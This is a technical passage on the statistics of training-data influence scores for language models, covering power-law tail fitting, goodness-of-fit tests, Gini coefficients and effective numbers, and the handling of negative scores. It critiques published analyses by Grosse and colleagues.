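*Gini-stable Lorenz curves* gives this formula with α in place of ζ. A reader who enters a density exponent of 2.1 as α gets a Gini coefficient of 0.31 instead of 0.83, and could miss the mistake because 0.31 is a plausible value. The table shows how much the choice of exponent matters for the three queries.

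| Query | ζ | Top 1% | Gini | ζ | Top 1% | Gini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| | *α is the density exponent* | | | *α is the tail exponent* | | |
| Paperclips | 1.1 | 66% | 0.83 | 2.1 | 9.0% | 0.31 |
| Shutdown | 1.28 | 37% | 0.64 | 2.28 | 7.5% | 0.28 |
| Water | 1.57 | 19% | 0.47 | 2.57 | 6.0% | 0.24 |

Small errors in the exponent have large effects on the estimated share when the exponent is close to 1. For the paperclips query, the top 1 per cent would hold 80 per cent of the total if the tail exponent were one standard error below 1.1, and 55 per cent if it were one standard error above. An exponent two standard errors below 1.1 would be almost exactly 1. If the exponent is 1 or less, the mean is infinite and the formula no longer applies. Newman explains that the share of any top fraction then approaches 100 per cent as the sample grows.

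The fit covers only 0.01 per cent of the sequences, so none of these figures estimates concentration in the whole corpus. Suppose the 500 sequences in the tail follow a power law with an exponent of 1.1, and scores are measured in multiples of the cutoff. The tail sequences then average 11 and total about 5,500. If the other 4,999,500 sequences average 0.01, they total about 50,000, and the tail holds 10 per cent of the influence. If they average 0.001, they total about 5,000, and the tail holds 52 per cent, although the fitted exponent is the same.

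For the same reason, the observed top-1-per-cent shares of 12 to 52 per cent can't be used to determine what α means, and they also come from a smaller model than the fits. The exponent does describe how influence is divided within the tail. With an exponent of 1.1, the top five of the 500 sequences would hold up to about two thirds of the tail's total influence, compared with about a tenth at 2.1.

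### How the statistics depend on the size of the scan

The tail alone is enough to predict how some statistics change when a scan gets larger. Newman gives a quick argument for the highest score. In a scan of n documents, about one document should lie above the score at which the survival function equals 1/n. Solving for that score gives

$$s_{(1)}\sim n^{1/\zeta}.$$

The total of all scores grows roughly in proportion to n when the mean is finite, so the top document's share changes as n to the power (1/ζ) − 1. With ζ = 1.1, making the scan ten times as large raises the highest score about eightfold and lowers the top document's share by only 19 per cent.

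The effective number of order 2 also needs the sum of squares. If the scores have a tail exponent of ζ, their squares have one of ζ/2, because a square exceeds y exactly when the score exceeds the square root of y. For ζ between 1 and 2, the squares have an exponent below 1 and thus no finite mean, so the few largest ones dominate their sum. The sum then grows at the same rate as the largest square. *On the Statistical Physics of Wealth Distribution* (2025) contains the general form of this result, that the sum of a series of power-law values grows in the same way as its maximum. Hence

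$$\sum_i s_i^2\sim n^{2/\zeta},\qquad D_2=\frac{\left(\sum_i s_i\right)^2}{\sum_i s_i^2}\sim\frac{n^2}{n^{2/\zeta}}=n^{\,2-2/\zeta}.$$

When ζ is above 2, the sum of squares grows in proportion to n and so does the effective number.

| ζ | Highest score after a tenfold scan | Top document's share | Effective number of order 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 8.1 times | 0.81 times | 1.5 times |
| 1.28 | 6.0 times | 0.60 times | 2.7 times |
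| 1.57 | 4.3 times | 0.43 times | 5.3 times |
| 2.1 | 3.0 times | 0.30 times | 10 times |

These rates describe large scans, and individual scans can differ from them considerably. A single new document with an extreme score can even lower the effective number. When the exponent is close to 1, the average score settles slowly and tends to keep rising as the scan grows, so the effective number grows somewhat faster than the table shows.

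An analyst who wants to extrapolate from a sample to a whole corpus needs to know which exponent a paper reports. Suppose a scan of 5 million sequences has an effective number of 2,000, and the corpus is a thousand times as large. The effective number for the corpus would be about 7,000 if the tail exponent were 1.1, but about 2 million if it were 2.1.

D₁ is less sensitive to the tail exponent ζ because entropy depends on the average of s ln s, which is finite for any ζ above 1. D₁ therefore eventually grows in proportion to n whether ζ is 1.1 or 2.1, as does D of any order below ζ. The share held by a fixed percentage of documents and the Gini coefficient approach constants as n grows, apart from the sampling bias described earlier.

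All of this assumes that the power law continues beyond the highest score in the scan, but it can't continue forever. A completion's probability can't exceed 1, so no document can actually raise the completion's log-probability by more than its information content. The distribution of real effects therefore has an upper limit and a finite variance. The rates in the table hold only while the scores are well below that limit.

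### Deciding how many sequences to scan

Grosse and colleagues fitted the tails to estimate how large an unfiltered scan would have to be to match the set they had filtered by word overlap. They defined a match as finding ten sequences with scores at least as high as the filtered set's top ten.

The calculation takes one step if the tenth-highest filtered score serves as the threshold t. A random sequence lands in the tail with probability 0.0001, and a sequence in the tail reaches t with probability (t/x_min) to the power −ζ. For an expected count of ten, the scan needs

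$$n=\frac{10}{0.0001}\left(\frac{t}{x_{\min}}\right)^{\zeta}=100{,}000\left(\frac{t}{x_{\min}}\right)^{\zeta}$$

sequences. The answer varied a good deal between queries, but for most of them Grosse and colleagues estimated that about 5 million would be enough. The original scan was that size, so for a query that needs exactly 5 million the threshold lies near the tenth-highest score already found, and the fit is hardly extrapolating. For higher thresholds the exponent matters more. Doubling t multiplies the required scan by 2.1 if ζ is 1.1, and by 4.3 if ζ is 2.1.

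A scan with an expected count of ten would, by chance, find fewer than ten nearly half the time. A scan twice as large has an expected count of twenty and would find fewer than ten only about 0.5 per cent of the time. The later scans of at least 10 million sequences had this margin, although Grosse and colleagues say they made those scans larger to be comprehensive.

The ambiguity of α does not affect the paper's estimate if the extrapolation followed the fitted curve, but it could mislead someone who repeats the calculation from the printed formula. With a tail exponent of 1.1, a scan of 5 million sequences corresponds to a threshold 35 times the cutoff. Entering 2.1 instead multiplies the scan size by 35, to 175 million.

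## Testing whether the tail is a power law at all

Maximum likelihood gives an exponent for any list of positive scores, even one that does not follow a power law. The extrapolations in the previous section assume that the scores do follow one. To test this assumption, Clauset and colleagues choose a cutoff, estimate the exponent, test the goodness of fit using synthetic samples, and compare the power law with rival distributions. Grosse and colleagues applied parts of this procedure to their influence scores, and the results support the power law less firmly than their main text suggests.

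### Straight lines on logarithmic plots

A power law forms a straight line on a log-log plot, so many researchers fit a line and estimate the exponent from its slope. In the simulation described earlier, the lines fitted to two histograms missed the true exponent by more than 1. Their nominal errors were only 0.05 and 0.02, so an analyst would not have known the estimates were that far off.

A straight line on a log-log plot is weak evidence that the data follow a power law. Clauset and colleagues drew 100 values each from a power law, an exponential distribution and a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithms of the values follow a bell curve. All three samples looked roughly straight. A regression line can also account for most of the variance in data from another distribution, so a high R² does not show that the data follow a power law.

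Grosse and colleagues point to the straight lines in their survival plots as qualitative confirmation of a power law. They also ran a formal test, which is the better evidence.

### Choosing the cutoff

A cutoff that is too low brings in scores that do not follow the power law, which biases the exponent. A cutoff that is too high discards valid scores and makes the estimate noisier. Clauset and colleagues try every possible cutoff, estimate the exponent for each, and measure the largest vertical gap between the survival function S of the scores in the tail and the fitted survival function P:

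$$D=\max_{x\ge x_{\min}}|S(x)-P(x)|.$$

This is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, or KS distance. They keep the cutoff that makes it smallest. For the ten-document example, some of the candidates are:

| Cutoff | Scores in the tail | Tail exponent ζ | KS distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 | 1.44 | 0.333 |
| 5 | 6 | 1.25 | 0.167 |
| 4 | 7 | 1.14 | 0.143 |
| 3 | 8 | 0.98 | 0.144 |
| 2 | 10 | 0.88 | 0.200 |

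The method selects a cutoff of 4 over a cutoff of 3 by a margin of 0.001. A cutoff of 4 implies a finite mean and a cutoff of 3 implies an infinite one, so ten scores are far too few. In simulations, Clauset and colleagues got good estimates of the cutoff when the tail had about 1,000 or more values.

Grosse and colleagues used the top 500 of 5 million sequences for every query and do not describe searching for the best cutoff. Fixed rules are common in finance, where analysts may take the largest √n values. That rule would keep about 2,200 sequences here, so 500 is comparatively strict. But a single cutoff is unlikely to suit all eight queries. If the power law for one query starts at the 200th score, the fit includes 300 scores that don't follow it.

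### Goodness of fit

Even scores drawn from a true power law deviate from the fitted curve by chance. The next step is to find out whether the observed gap is larger than chance would produce:

1. Fit the real scores and record the KS distance.
2. Generate a synthetic list of the same length. Each value comes from the fitted power law with a probability equal to the tail's share of the list. Otherwise, it is a random draw from the real scores below the cutoff.
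3. Fit a new power law to the synthetic list, with its own cutoff and exponent, and record the distance from this new fit.
4. Repeat many times. The p-value is the fraction of synthetic lists with a larger distance than the real one.

A high p-value therefore means the data are consistent with a power law, and Clauset and colleagues rule the power law out when p is 0.1 or below. Estimating p to within about 0.01 takes around 2,500 synthetic lists.

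Without the refitting in step 3, the p-value would be too high. The curve is fitted to the real scores, so they lie closer to it than to the true curve. Synthetic lists measured against that same curve would lack this advantage, and their distances would be too large. Virkar and Clauset (2014), in *Power-Law Distributions in Binned Empirical Data*, warn that even reusing the original cutoff makes the p-value unreliable.

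A high p-value can also mean that there are too few data to reject the power law. Virkar and Clauset applied the test to binned samples from a lognormal distribution. On average, the test did not reject the power law until the samples exceeded about 300 values, and coarser bins raised that number.

Clauset and colleagues ran the test on 24 data sets that other researchers thought might follow power laws, including city populations, word frequencies and the sizes of wars. Seventeen passed, and the seven that failed included earthquakes, forest fires and the fortunes of the richest Americans.

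### The p-values for influence scores

Grosse and colleagues report a p-value for each of their eight queries. Of the two paperclips queries, "Paperclips (large)" has the printed exponent of 2.1.

| Query | p-value |
|---|---|
| Shutdown | 0.92 |
| Bullet | 0.69 |
| Paperclips (large) | 0.60 |
| Rot23 | 0.58 |
| Paperclips | 0.43 |
| Superintelligent | 0.10 |
| Objective | 0.01 |
| Water | 0.01 |

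Grosse and colleagues write in their main text that the test fails to reject the power law, but in the appendix they count two rejections out of eight queries. A third query, "superintelligent", has a reported p-value of 0.1. Under the rule they quote, a p-value of 0.1 or below rules out the power law, so this query would be a third rejection unless its unrounded value is slightly above 0.1. In a similar case, Clauset and colleagues reported a p-value of 0.10 for the number of species per mammal genus and counted it as a pass.

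The two clear rejections are unlikely to be due to chance. If all eight tails followed power laws and the tests were independent, the probability of two or more p-values this low would be less than 1 per cent.

Grosse and colleagues' own test rejects the power law for "water", one of the three queries for which they report an infinite standard deviation. They derive that result from the exponent of the fitted power law, so the rejection removes the evidence for it and leaves two queries with that result. The standard deviation for "water" could still be infinite, because the tail could follow a power law from a higher cutoff.

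The p-values may also be too high, because Grosse and colleagues may not have refitted the power law to each synthetic sample. They write that they compared the samples with "the hypothesis distribution" and do not mention refitting. They had fixed the cutoff in advance, so only the exponent would have needed refitting. We can calculate the possible error because the logarithm of the ratio of a power-law score to its cutoff follows an exponential distribution, and statisticians have tabulated the KS test for that distribution both with and without refitting. For 500 scores, a p-value of 0.10 without refitting corresponds to about 0.02 with it, and 0.43 to about 0.2. If they did not refit, "superintelligent" clearly fails the test, but the five queries at the top of the table still pass.

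### Rival distributions

A power law can pass the goodness-of-fit test although another distribution fits better. The last step compares the two directly. For each score in the tail, the analyst takes the log-likelihood under the power law minus the log-likelihood under the rival, with both fitted by maximum likelihood. The sum of these differences is the log-likelihood ratio R. If σ is the standard deviation of the individual differences and n is the number of scores, the test statistic is

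$$\frac{R}{\sigma\sqrt n}.$$

A positive value favours the power law and a negative value favours the rival, but the sign means little if the statistic is close to zero. Clauset and colleagues trust the sign only if chance would produce a value at least this far from zero less than 10 per cent of the time.

In the ten-document example with a cutoff of 4, R is 0.65, which favours the power law over an exponential distribution. The test statistic is 0.46, and chance would produce a value at least this far from zero about 65 per cent of the time. The seven scores therefore do not rule out an exponential distribution, even though its tail is much thinner.

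These comparisons weakened the case for many of the 17 data sets that had passed the goodness-of-fit test. Clauset and colleagues found only one data set of the 24, the frequencies of words in *Moby Dick*, for which the power law fitted well and no rival was plausible. They could rule out the lognormal only for the sizes of web downloads, where the power law had failed the goodness-of-fit test. They conclude that the lognormal and the power law are so similar over realistic ranges that telling them apart takes an extremely large data set.

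Another alternative is a power law with an exponential cutoff, which follows a power law at first and then falls faster. The cutoff limits the highest values and is unrelated to x_min. This model fitted clearly better than the pure power law for nine data sets, including the intensity of solar flares, for which the pure power law had a p-value of 1.00. The p-value of 0.92 for the shutdown query is therefore not evidence against a power law with a cutoff.

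Grosse and colleagues compared the power law with exponential, Weibull, exponential Weibull, Rayleigh, Gumbel and generalised extreme value distributions, and found that the power law fitted best for most queries. They do not report whether the differences in fit were larger than chance would produce. Several of these alternatives have thin tails, which makes them easy to outperform. The generalised extreme value distribution is a stronger alternative, but with a positive shape parameter its tail approaches a power law.

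The list leaves out the lognormal and the power law with an exponential cutoff. The cutoff form is a natural candidate for influence because the real effects have an upper limit, as explained in the previous section.

The lognormal is also a serious possibility, because the KS test could hardly have detected it. If the scores were lognormal throughout, the survival function of the top 0.01 per cent would differ from the best-fitting power law by at most about 1.2 percentage points, however wide the lognormal was. With 500 scores, chance alone typically produces a gap of about 3 points. Having more scores than the 300 values in Virkar and Clauset's experiment does not help much, because their lower bound of 16 corresponds to the top 11 per cent of their lognormal, where the curve bends much more than in the top 0.01 per cent.

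A lognormal could also reproduce the published exponents. If 2.1 is the density exponent for the large paperclips query, a lognormal whose logarithm has a standard deviation of 3.8 would give the same fit. A lognormal has a finite variance, so the standard deviations can be infinite only if the distribution is not lognormal. Grosse and colleagues did not list the lognormal among the distributions they tried.

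### Near-duplicate texts

The goodness-of-fit test assumes that the scores are independent, and it can wrongly reject a power law when they are not. In *Testing statistical laws in complex systems*, Gerlach and Altmann (2019) generated data sets of 100,000 values from a process that follows a power law in the long run, but in which each value depends on the one before. The standard test rejected the power law in nearly every data set. Values became independent only when they were about 407 steps apart, so each data set contained the equivalent of about 245 independent values. Chance deviations from the power law were therefore larger than they would be for 100,000 independent values, which led the test to reject it.

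Gerlach and Altmann shuffle the data, draw smaller samples from them, and repeat the test at different sample sizes. With no more than 245 values, the test wrongly rejected the power law 5 per cent of the time, matching the significance level they used. They then tested four real data sets against the laws that other researchers had proposed for them. At full sample size, the test rejected all four laws. After the correction, it still rejected the power law for connections between Internet networks but no longer rejected the other three, although they call the result for word frequencies uncertain.

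A small p-value is therefore evidence that the power law and independence assumptions do not both hold, as *Statistical Laws in Complex Systems* (2024) also emphasises. Near-duplicate texts also make the scores dependent, as noted in the previous section, though Gerlach and Altmann do not discuss them.

Duplicate pages could explain the two clear rejections. A p-value of 0.01 from 500 scores would rise above 0.1 if the scores were equivalent to fewer than about 300 independent ones, which would require an average of only 1.7 copies per page. But Grosse and colleagues scanned a random fraction of their corpus, which rarely includes two copies of the same page unless the page is very common. Duplicates are a greater concern when researchers score a complete fine-tuning set. In either case, researchers can remove near-duplicates from the tail and repeat the test.

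If the tails of the queries that passed contain many duplicates, their effective sample sizes are even smaller than 500. The test then had even less chance of detecting a rival distribution, so passing it is weaker evidence for a power law.

### The dispute over scale-free networks

Network scientists have argued about the same test for years. They call a network scale-free if the number of connections each node has, called its degree, follows a power law across nodes. Many researchers considered this typical of real networks, from the Internet to protein interactions.

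Broido and Clauset (2018), in *Scale-free networks are rare*, tested 927 network data sets with the procedure described above and defined several levels of evidence. The strongest level required a density exponent between 2 and 3, more than 50 nodes in the tail, a pass on the goodness-of-fit test in at least 90 per cent of the graphs derived from the data set, and no better-fitting rival in at least 95 per cent of those graphs. Only 4 per cent of the data sets met this standard, and 52 per cent showed the weakest level. In the published version, Broido and Clauset (2019) add that a lognormal fitted most networks as well as a power law or better.

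Voitalov, van der Hoorn and colleagues (2018), in *Scale-Free Networks Well Done*, object that the test requires a pure power law above the cutoff, which noisy real processes hardly ever produce. Even preferential attachment, the textbook model in which new nodes tend to connect to well-connected ones, does not produce a pure power law. They use a broader definition from statistics, in which the survival function only has to have the form

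$$P(x)=\ell(x)\,x^{-\zeta},\qquad \lim_{x\to\infty}\frac{\ell(tx)}{\ell(x)}=1\ \text{ for every } t>0.$$

The factor ℓ can be a constant or a logarithm, for example. It can bend the curve anywhere in the observed range, as long as its effect fades at very high values.

This definition leads to extreme value theory, which studies how the maximum of a sample behaves as the sample grows. Its central quantity, the extreme value index ξ, equals 1/ζ for a power-law tail in the broad sense and is zero or negative for every other distribution to which the theory applies, including the lognormal. Voitalov and colleagues use three estimators of ξ that converge to the right value for any distribution covered by their definition. They call a network power-law if all three estimates exceed 1/4, a threshold they describe as arbitrary, and not power-law if any estimate is zero or negative. By this standard,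 49 per cent of the undirected networks in their collection had power-law degrees.

They give no p-value, arguing that the broad definition makes a hypothesis test impossible. At any sample size, some distributions in the class look nothing like a power law, and some outside it look exactly like one.

Influence scores illustrate the difficulty. One of the three methods, the Hill estimator, is the maximum-likelihood fit from the previous section. It averages logarithms that are never negative, so it cannot give a negative index. The moments estimator can. If M₁ is the average of ln(x/x_min) in the tail and M₂ is the average of its square, it is

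$$\hat\xi=M_1+1-\frac{1}{2}\left(1-\frac{M_1^2}{M_2}\right)^{-1}.$$

For a pure power law, M₂ is twice M₁², and the formula reduces to M₁. The lognormal that matches the large paperclips query has a true index of 0, but the top 0.01 per cent of its scores would give an estimate of about 0.86. An analyst who applied the rule to this estimate would conclude with some confidence that the lognormal is a power law.

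Virkar and Clauset had already defended the stricter approach. They accept that it can miss a power law that begins beyond the observed values, but in their view such a power law does not describe the data researchers can measure. *True scale-free networks hidden by finite size effects* (2019) instead compares networks with smaller random samples of their own nodes to check whether the degree distributions change with size as they should in a scale-free network. It finds that many networks pass this test. In *Rare and everywhere*, a commentary on the debate, Holme (2019) argues that clearer terminology would remove much of the controversy.

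The figures of 4 and 49 per cent come from different collections of networks and use different definitions, so they do not contradict each other. The strict definition is more useful for influence scores. The broad one concerns values that increase without limit, but a document's real effect on a completion has an upper limit. The practical question is whether a power law describes the range of scores that occurs in the corpus.

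### Conclusions that need a power law

Calculating top shares, Gini coefficients and effective numbers directly from the scores requires no assumption about their distribution. Neither does the observation that none of the eight plotted queries has a score above 1 nat. Taleb and Douady's warning that samples understate top shares also applies to heavy-tailed data that do not follow a power law.

Some planning requires knowing only that the tail is heavy. Clauset and colleagues give the example of network engineers, who may be able to prepare for rare overloads without knowing whether the load follows a power law. The scan size that Grosse and colleagues estimated doesn't depend on a power law for most queries either, because the estimate involved little extrapolation and any curve that fits the scores would give a similar answer.

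The following conclusions do need a power law:

- a top share or Gini coefficient calculated from the exponent, for which the power law must hold over the whole range of scores
- an infinite variance, for which it must continue indefinitely
- the rates at which the highest score and the effective number of order 2 grow with the scan, for which it must continue up to the size of the larger scan

Two distributions that fit equally well can diverge quickly when extrapolated to a larger corpus. For the large paperclips query, with a tail exponent of 1.1, the power law predicts that the highest of 5 million scores will be about 280 times the cutoff, while the matching lognormal predicts about 170 times. The maximum varies too much between scans for a single scan to show which distribution is right. For a corpus a thousand times as large, the predictions are about 150,000 and 15,000 times the cutoff.

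## Negative influence and the choice of total

A power-law fit uses only the highest scores, so negative scores do not affect it. Top shares, Gini coefficients and effective numbers are all calculated from a total, which depends on how the analyst treats documents that push the model away from the behaviour. The ten-document example contains no such documents. Suppose we add ten, with scores of −30, −15, −10, −8, −7, −6, −5, −4, −3 and −2. The positive total is still 100. The gross total, which adds the absolute values, is 190, and the net total is 100 − 90 = 10.

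| Scores and total used | Share of the top document | Gini coefficient | Effective number of order 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive scores only, total 100 | 40% | 0.516 | 4.43 |
| Absolute scores, gross total 190 | 21% | 0.475 | 9.79 |
| Signed scores, net total 10 | 400% | 13.96 | 0.027 |

### The net total

The net total is the estimated effect of all twenty documents together. The figure of 400 per cent is correct as a statement about removal, because removing the top document would lower the combined effect by 40, from 10 to −30. But it does not work as a share. The cumulative share of the highest-scoring documents rises to 1,000 per cent at the tenth document, then falls back to 100 per cent as the negative scores are added. One more document with a score of −10 would make the total zero and every share undefined. If its score were −12, the net total would be −2 and the top document's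 share would be −2,000 per cent.

The Gini coefficient exceeds 1 because its denominator, twice the average score, shrinks. The average difference between two scores is 13.96 for the twenty documents, only a little more than the 10.32 for the original ten. But the average score has fallen from 10 to 0.5, so the coefficient is 13.96/(2 × 0.5) = 13.96. The Lorenz curve drops to −900 per cent over the ten negative documents before it climbs to 100 per cent, so the area between the curve and the line of equality can be many times larger than the triangle below that line. With non-negative scores, the area cannot exceed that triangle.

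De Battisti, Porro and Vernizzi (2019), in *The Gini coefficient and the case of negative values*, point out that when some values are negative, even a Gini coefficient below 1 no longer measures the distance to maximum inequality. The numerator includes the area where the Lorenz curve falls below the horizontal axis, but the denominator does not. The coefficient then only compares the spread of the values with their mean.

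The effective number of 0.027 is the squared net total divided by the sum of squared scores, 100/3,686. It can't be below 1 when all scores are non-negative, but here the two largest shares are 4 and −3, with squares of 16 and 9. At order 1, the formula is undefined because it includes the logarithm of a negative share.

A result below 1 at least warns the analyst that something is wrong. In a large scan the result can look reasonable, because it depends on the effective number from absolute scores as well as on the cancellation:

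$$D_2^{\text{net}}=\left(\frac{\text{net total}}{\text{gross total}}\right)^{2}D_2^{\text{gross}}.$$

If a scan has an effective number of 2 million by absolute scores, and the net total is 1 per cent of the gross total, the signed formula gives 200. That figure looks plausible, but it mostly reflects the cancellation between positive and negative scores.

### Why the net total tends towards zero

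For influence functions, a small net total is to be expected. At the minimum of the average training loss, the gradients of all N documents add up to zero, and so do their scores:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{N}I_f(z_i)=-\nabla f^\top H^{-1}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\nabla L(z_i,\theta^\star)=0.$$

Giving every document the same extra weight multiplies the whole loss by a constant, which does not move its minimum, so the influences of all documents would sum to zero for a model trained to that minimum. Developers usually stop training language models before the minimum, weight decay adds a term to the loss, and a scan covers only part of the corpus. Actual net totals therefore differ from zero, partly for reasons unrelated to the query.

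The net total has a different meaning in the framework of Dagli and colleagues, who start from the effects of removing whole subsets. Their additivity assumption also covers the full training set, so the scores should add up to the difference in loss between the trained model and a model without any training data. This difference is a sensible denominator, but additivity would have to hold even for removing all the data, which is the largest change possible. A document's share could also still exceed 100 per cent if other documents had scores of the opposite sign.

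### Absolute values

Absolute scores avoid all these impossible results, and Dagli and colleagues use them in their Gini coefficients and top shares. However, the resulting statistics do not depend on the signs of the scores, so they would also be 0.475 and 9.79 if all twenty documents supported the behaviour.

For an auditor who wants to remove the sources of a behaviour, the relevant effective number is 4.43, not 9.79, because only ten of the twenty documents support the behaviour. The other ten have an effective number of 5.67. When the two groups have similar totals and similar effective numbers, as here, the effective number from absolute scores is close to the sum of the two. The gross total is useful for other purposes, for example finding every document that influences an output in either direction.

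### Positive scores only, or two separate tails

Keeping only the positive scores gives shares that are easy to interpret, but the analyst has to decide whether to set the other documents' scores to zero or drop those documents from the list. The Gini coefficient is 0.758 if they are set to zero, which makes half the list zeros, and 0.516 if they are dropped. De Battisti and colleagues prove that dropping them never gives a higher coefficient than setting them to zero, and that neither gives a higher coefficient than the signed scores do, as long as the net total is positive.

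The choice also affects the share of influence that comes from a fixed percentage of documents, just as adding documents with zero influence does. It does not affect the effective number of documents or the top document's share.

Dropping the negative scores also hides how much negative influence other documents have on the behaviour. The positive-only statistics for the twenty documents would be the same whether the negative scores added up to −9 or −900.

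Reporting the two tails separately keeps this information:

| | Total | Largest share | Gini coefficient | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supporting documents | 100 | 40% | 0.516 | 4.43 |
| Opposing documents | −90 | 33% | 0.418 | 5.67 |

The analyst needs to report the totals as well as the shares, because 33 per cent of 90 is less influence than 33 per cent of 900. The split into positive and negative tails is unreliable near zero, where a small error can change a score's sign. Such errors hardly affect the largest shares or the effective number of order 2, but they can alter the number of documents in each tail and therefore the Gini coefficient.

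### Rescaled Gini coefficients

Economists faced the same problem with incomes and capital gains, since a household or business can make a loss. Chen, Tsaur and Rhai (1982), in *The Gini Coefficient and Negative Income*, proposed adding the area below the horizontal axis to the denominator. If G is the ordinary coefficient from signed scores and A is that area, their index for a long list is

$$G_C=\frac{G}{1+2A}.$$

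Berrebi and Silber (1985) completed the formula for lists in which the Lorenz curve crosses the axis partway through a document's score. In the example, A is 6.49, so the index is 13.96/13.97 = 0.999. De Battisti and colleagues use a version for short lists, which gives exactly 1.

The index cannot exceed 1, but it can be at or near 1 for very different sets of scores. In the short-list version, it equals 1 whenever all the scores except the highest add up to zero or less. In *Inequality measures and the issue of negative income*, Raffinetti, Siletti and Vernizzi calculated the index for three sets of ten incomes, each with a highest value of 45.01. The other nine incomes were all −5 in the first set, one −45 and eight zeros in the second, and five losses of different sizes and four zeros in the third. The index rounded to 1 for all three. As the net total approaches zero, A grows without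 limit and the index approaches 1, so the index is a poor choice for influence scores.

The alternative in Raffinetti, Siletti and Vernizzi (2015), *On the Gini coefficient normalization when attributes with negative values are considered*, divides by the gross total:

$$G_R=\frac{\sum_{i}\sum_{j}|s_i-s_j|}{2(n-1)\sum_i|s_i|}.$$

This index reaches 1 when one document has the entire positive total, another has the entire negative total and the rest score zero. For the three sets of incomes it is 0.556, 1 and 0.835. For the twenty documents it is 0.773, or 0.735 with n in place of n − 1, as in the Gini formula used elsewhere here. The 0.735 also equals the signed coefficient times the net total divided by the gross total, 13.96 × 10/190. Unlike the index of Chen and colleagues, this one works when the net total is zero or negative.

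Low values of the index are harder to interpret. Ten documents with a score of 10 and ten with a score of −10 have an index of 0.5, although all twenty scores have the same magnitude. For scores that scatter randomly around zero, the index is 0.707 under a Gaussian distribution and 0.75 under a Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails. The example's 0.735 lies between the two, so random scores could easily have produced it.

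The index can also rise when the scores become more equal. Suppose influence moves from higher to lower scores until the top document has 10 and the other nineteen have zero. Every transfer reduces inequality, but the index (with n in the denominator) rises from 0.735 to 0.95 because the gross total falls from 190 to 10.

De Battisti and colleagues compared the methods on the financial capital gains of Italian households. In the 1987 survey, 4.6 per cent of the households had losses, and in 2014, 8.6 per cent did.

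| Method | 1987 | 2014 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Gini coefficient with signed values | 0.876 | 3.380 |
| Losses set to zero | 0.730 | 0.845 |
| Losses dropped | 0.717 | 0.830 |
| Chen and colleagues, as completed by Berrebi and Silber | 0.818 | 0.997 |
| Raffinetti and colleagues | 0.748 | 0.884 |
| Net total divided by gross total | 0.854 | 0.262 |

All five coefficients rise, but the ordinary one almost quadruples while the one with losses set to zero rises by 16 per cent. Most of the difference comes from the net total, which falls from 85 to 26 per cent of the gross total. De Battisti and colleagues suggest dropping negative values if they make up less than 1 per cent of the data, setting them to zero if they make up 1 to 5 per cent, and otherwise using the rescaled index of Raffinetti and colleagues. They prefer to report that index alongside the ordinary coefficient, not instead of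 it. When about half the scores in a scan are negative, their rule allows only the rescaled index.

### Net over gross as a measure of cancellation

The last row of the household table, the absolute net total divided by the gross total, is useful on its own. It is 1 if all scores have the same sign and 0 if they cancel exactly. For the twenty documents it is 10/190, or 0.053.

Whether a ratio of 0.053 is low depends on the number of documents. If each score kept its size but had its sign set by a coin toss, the net total would average zero, with a standard deviation equal to the square root of the sum of squared scores. Dividing this standard deviation by the gross total gives the ratio of the L2 norm to the L1 norm, which is 1/√D₂, where D₂ is the effective number from absolute scores. In the example, the typical ratio under random signs is 1/√9.79 = 0.32. The actual ratio is about a sixth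 of that, so the scores cancel more closely than they typically would with random signs. In a scan where D₂ is 2 million, the typical ratio would be 0.0007. A ratio of 0.01 would be fourteen times that, even though 99 per cent of the gross total cancels. Near-duplicates make the comparison less reliable, because copies of the same page tend to have the same sign.

The same reasoning explains the strange effective number of 0.027. The squared net total divided by the sum of squares averages 1 when the signs are random. It therefore measures the imbalance between positive and negative scores and is a poor measure of the number of contributing documents.

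For the complete training set of a fully converged model, the ratio is zero for the reason given above, no matter how many documents contribute. The ratio is more informative for parts of a list. Among the sixteen documents with absolute scores of 10 or less, the positive scores add up to 40 and the negative ones to −45, a ratio of 0.06. Among the four with larger absolute scores, the positive scores add up to 60 and the negative ones to −45, a ratio of 0.14. With millions of scores, an analyst could plot this ratio against absolute score to see where positive scores begin to outweigh negative ones.

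### Random scores and the top 1 per cent

The published pretraining shares of 12 to 52 per cent count only positive scores. Grosse and colleagues explain in a footnote why this could understate concentration. Part of the score distribution may behave like a random walk, with many sequences pushing the probability in random directions that largely cancel. If the analyst sets the negative scores to zero, the positive ones add up instead of cancelling. Grosse and colleagues knew of no good way to correct this.

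Suppose a thousand sequences each have a score of 0.01, for a total of 10, and a million others each score 0.0001 or −0.0001 at random. The random group typically changes the net total by only about 0.1, but its positive half adds about 50 to the positive total. The thousand sequences therefore account for nearly all of the net total but only 10/60, or 17 per cent, of the positive total.

One possible correction is to assume that the noise is symmetric around zero and subtract the magnitudes of the negative scores from the positive scores. This works only if all negative scores are noise. In an image-classification test by Dagli and colleagues, the training examples with the most negative scores often belonged to classes easily confused with the right one, such as dogs or deer for a picture of a cat. Subtracting the magnitudes of those scores would remove real influence from the positive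 scores.

Noise can also make a top share look impressive when no sequence has any real influence. If all the scores in a scan are random values around zero, the highest 1 per cent still hold much more than 1 per cent of the positive total. For a Laplace distribution, the top 1 per cent have an average score 4.91 times as high as the average positive score. Positive scores are fifty times as numerous as the scores in the top 1 per cent, so the share is 4.91/50, or 9.8 per cent. The same calculation is possible for other symmetric distributions, including Student's t, which has power-law tails:

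| Distribution of scores around zero | Top 1% of all scores, as a share of the positive total |
|---|---|
| Gaussian | 6.7% |
| Laplace | 9.8% |
| Student's t with a tail exponent of 3 | 12.7% |
| Student's t with a tail exponent of 2 | 19.9% |

The lowest share that Grosse and colleagues observed was 12 per cent. This is less than twice the Gaussian figure, about 2 percentage points above the Laplace figure and slightly below the figure in the third row. For that query, the top share alone is not evidence that a small group of sequences had a real effect.

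These figures assume that the top 1 per cent refers to all scanned sequences, as Grosse and colleagues describe their plot. If it referred only to sequences with positive influence, the Gaussian and Laplace figures would fall to 3.6 and 5.6 per cent, and the observed 12 per cent would exceed them by a wider margin.

A share of 52 per cent is far more than Gaussian or Laplace noise can produce. Scores with a tail exponent well below 2 could produce it even if they were symmetric around zero, so comparing the two tails would help to interpret it. If the lowest 1 per cent of scores held as large a share of the negative total, and the two totals were similar, the high positive share would reflect heavy tails on both sides rather than a surplus of documents that support the behaviour.

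### Large negative scores for leaked test problems

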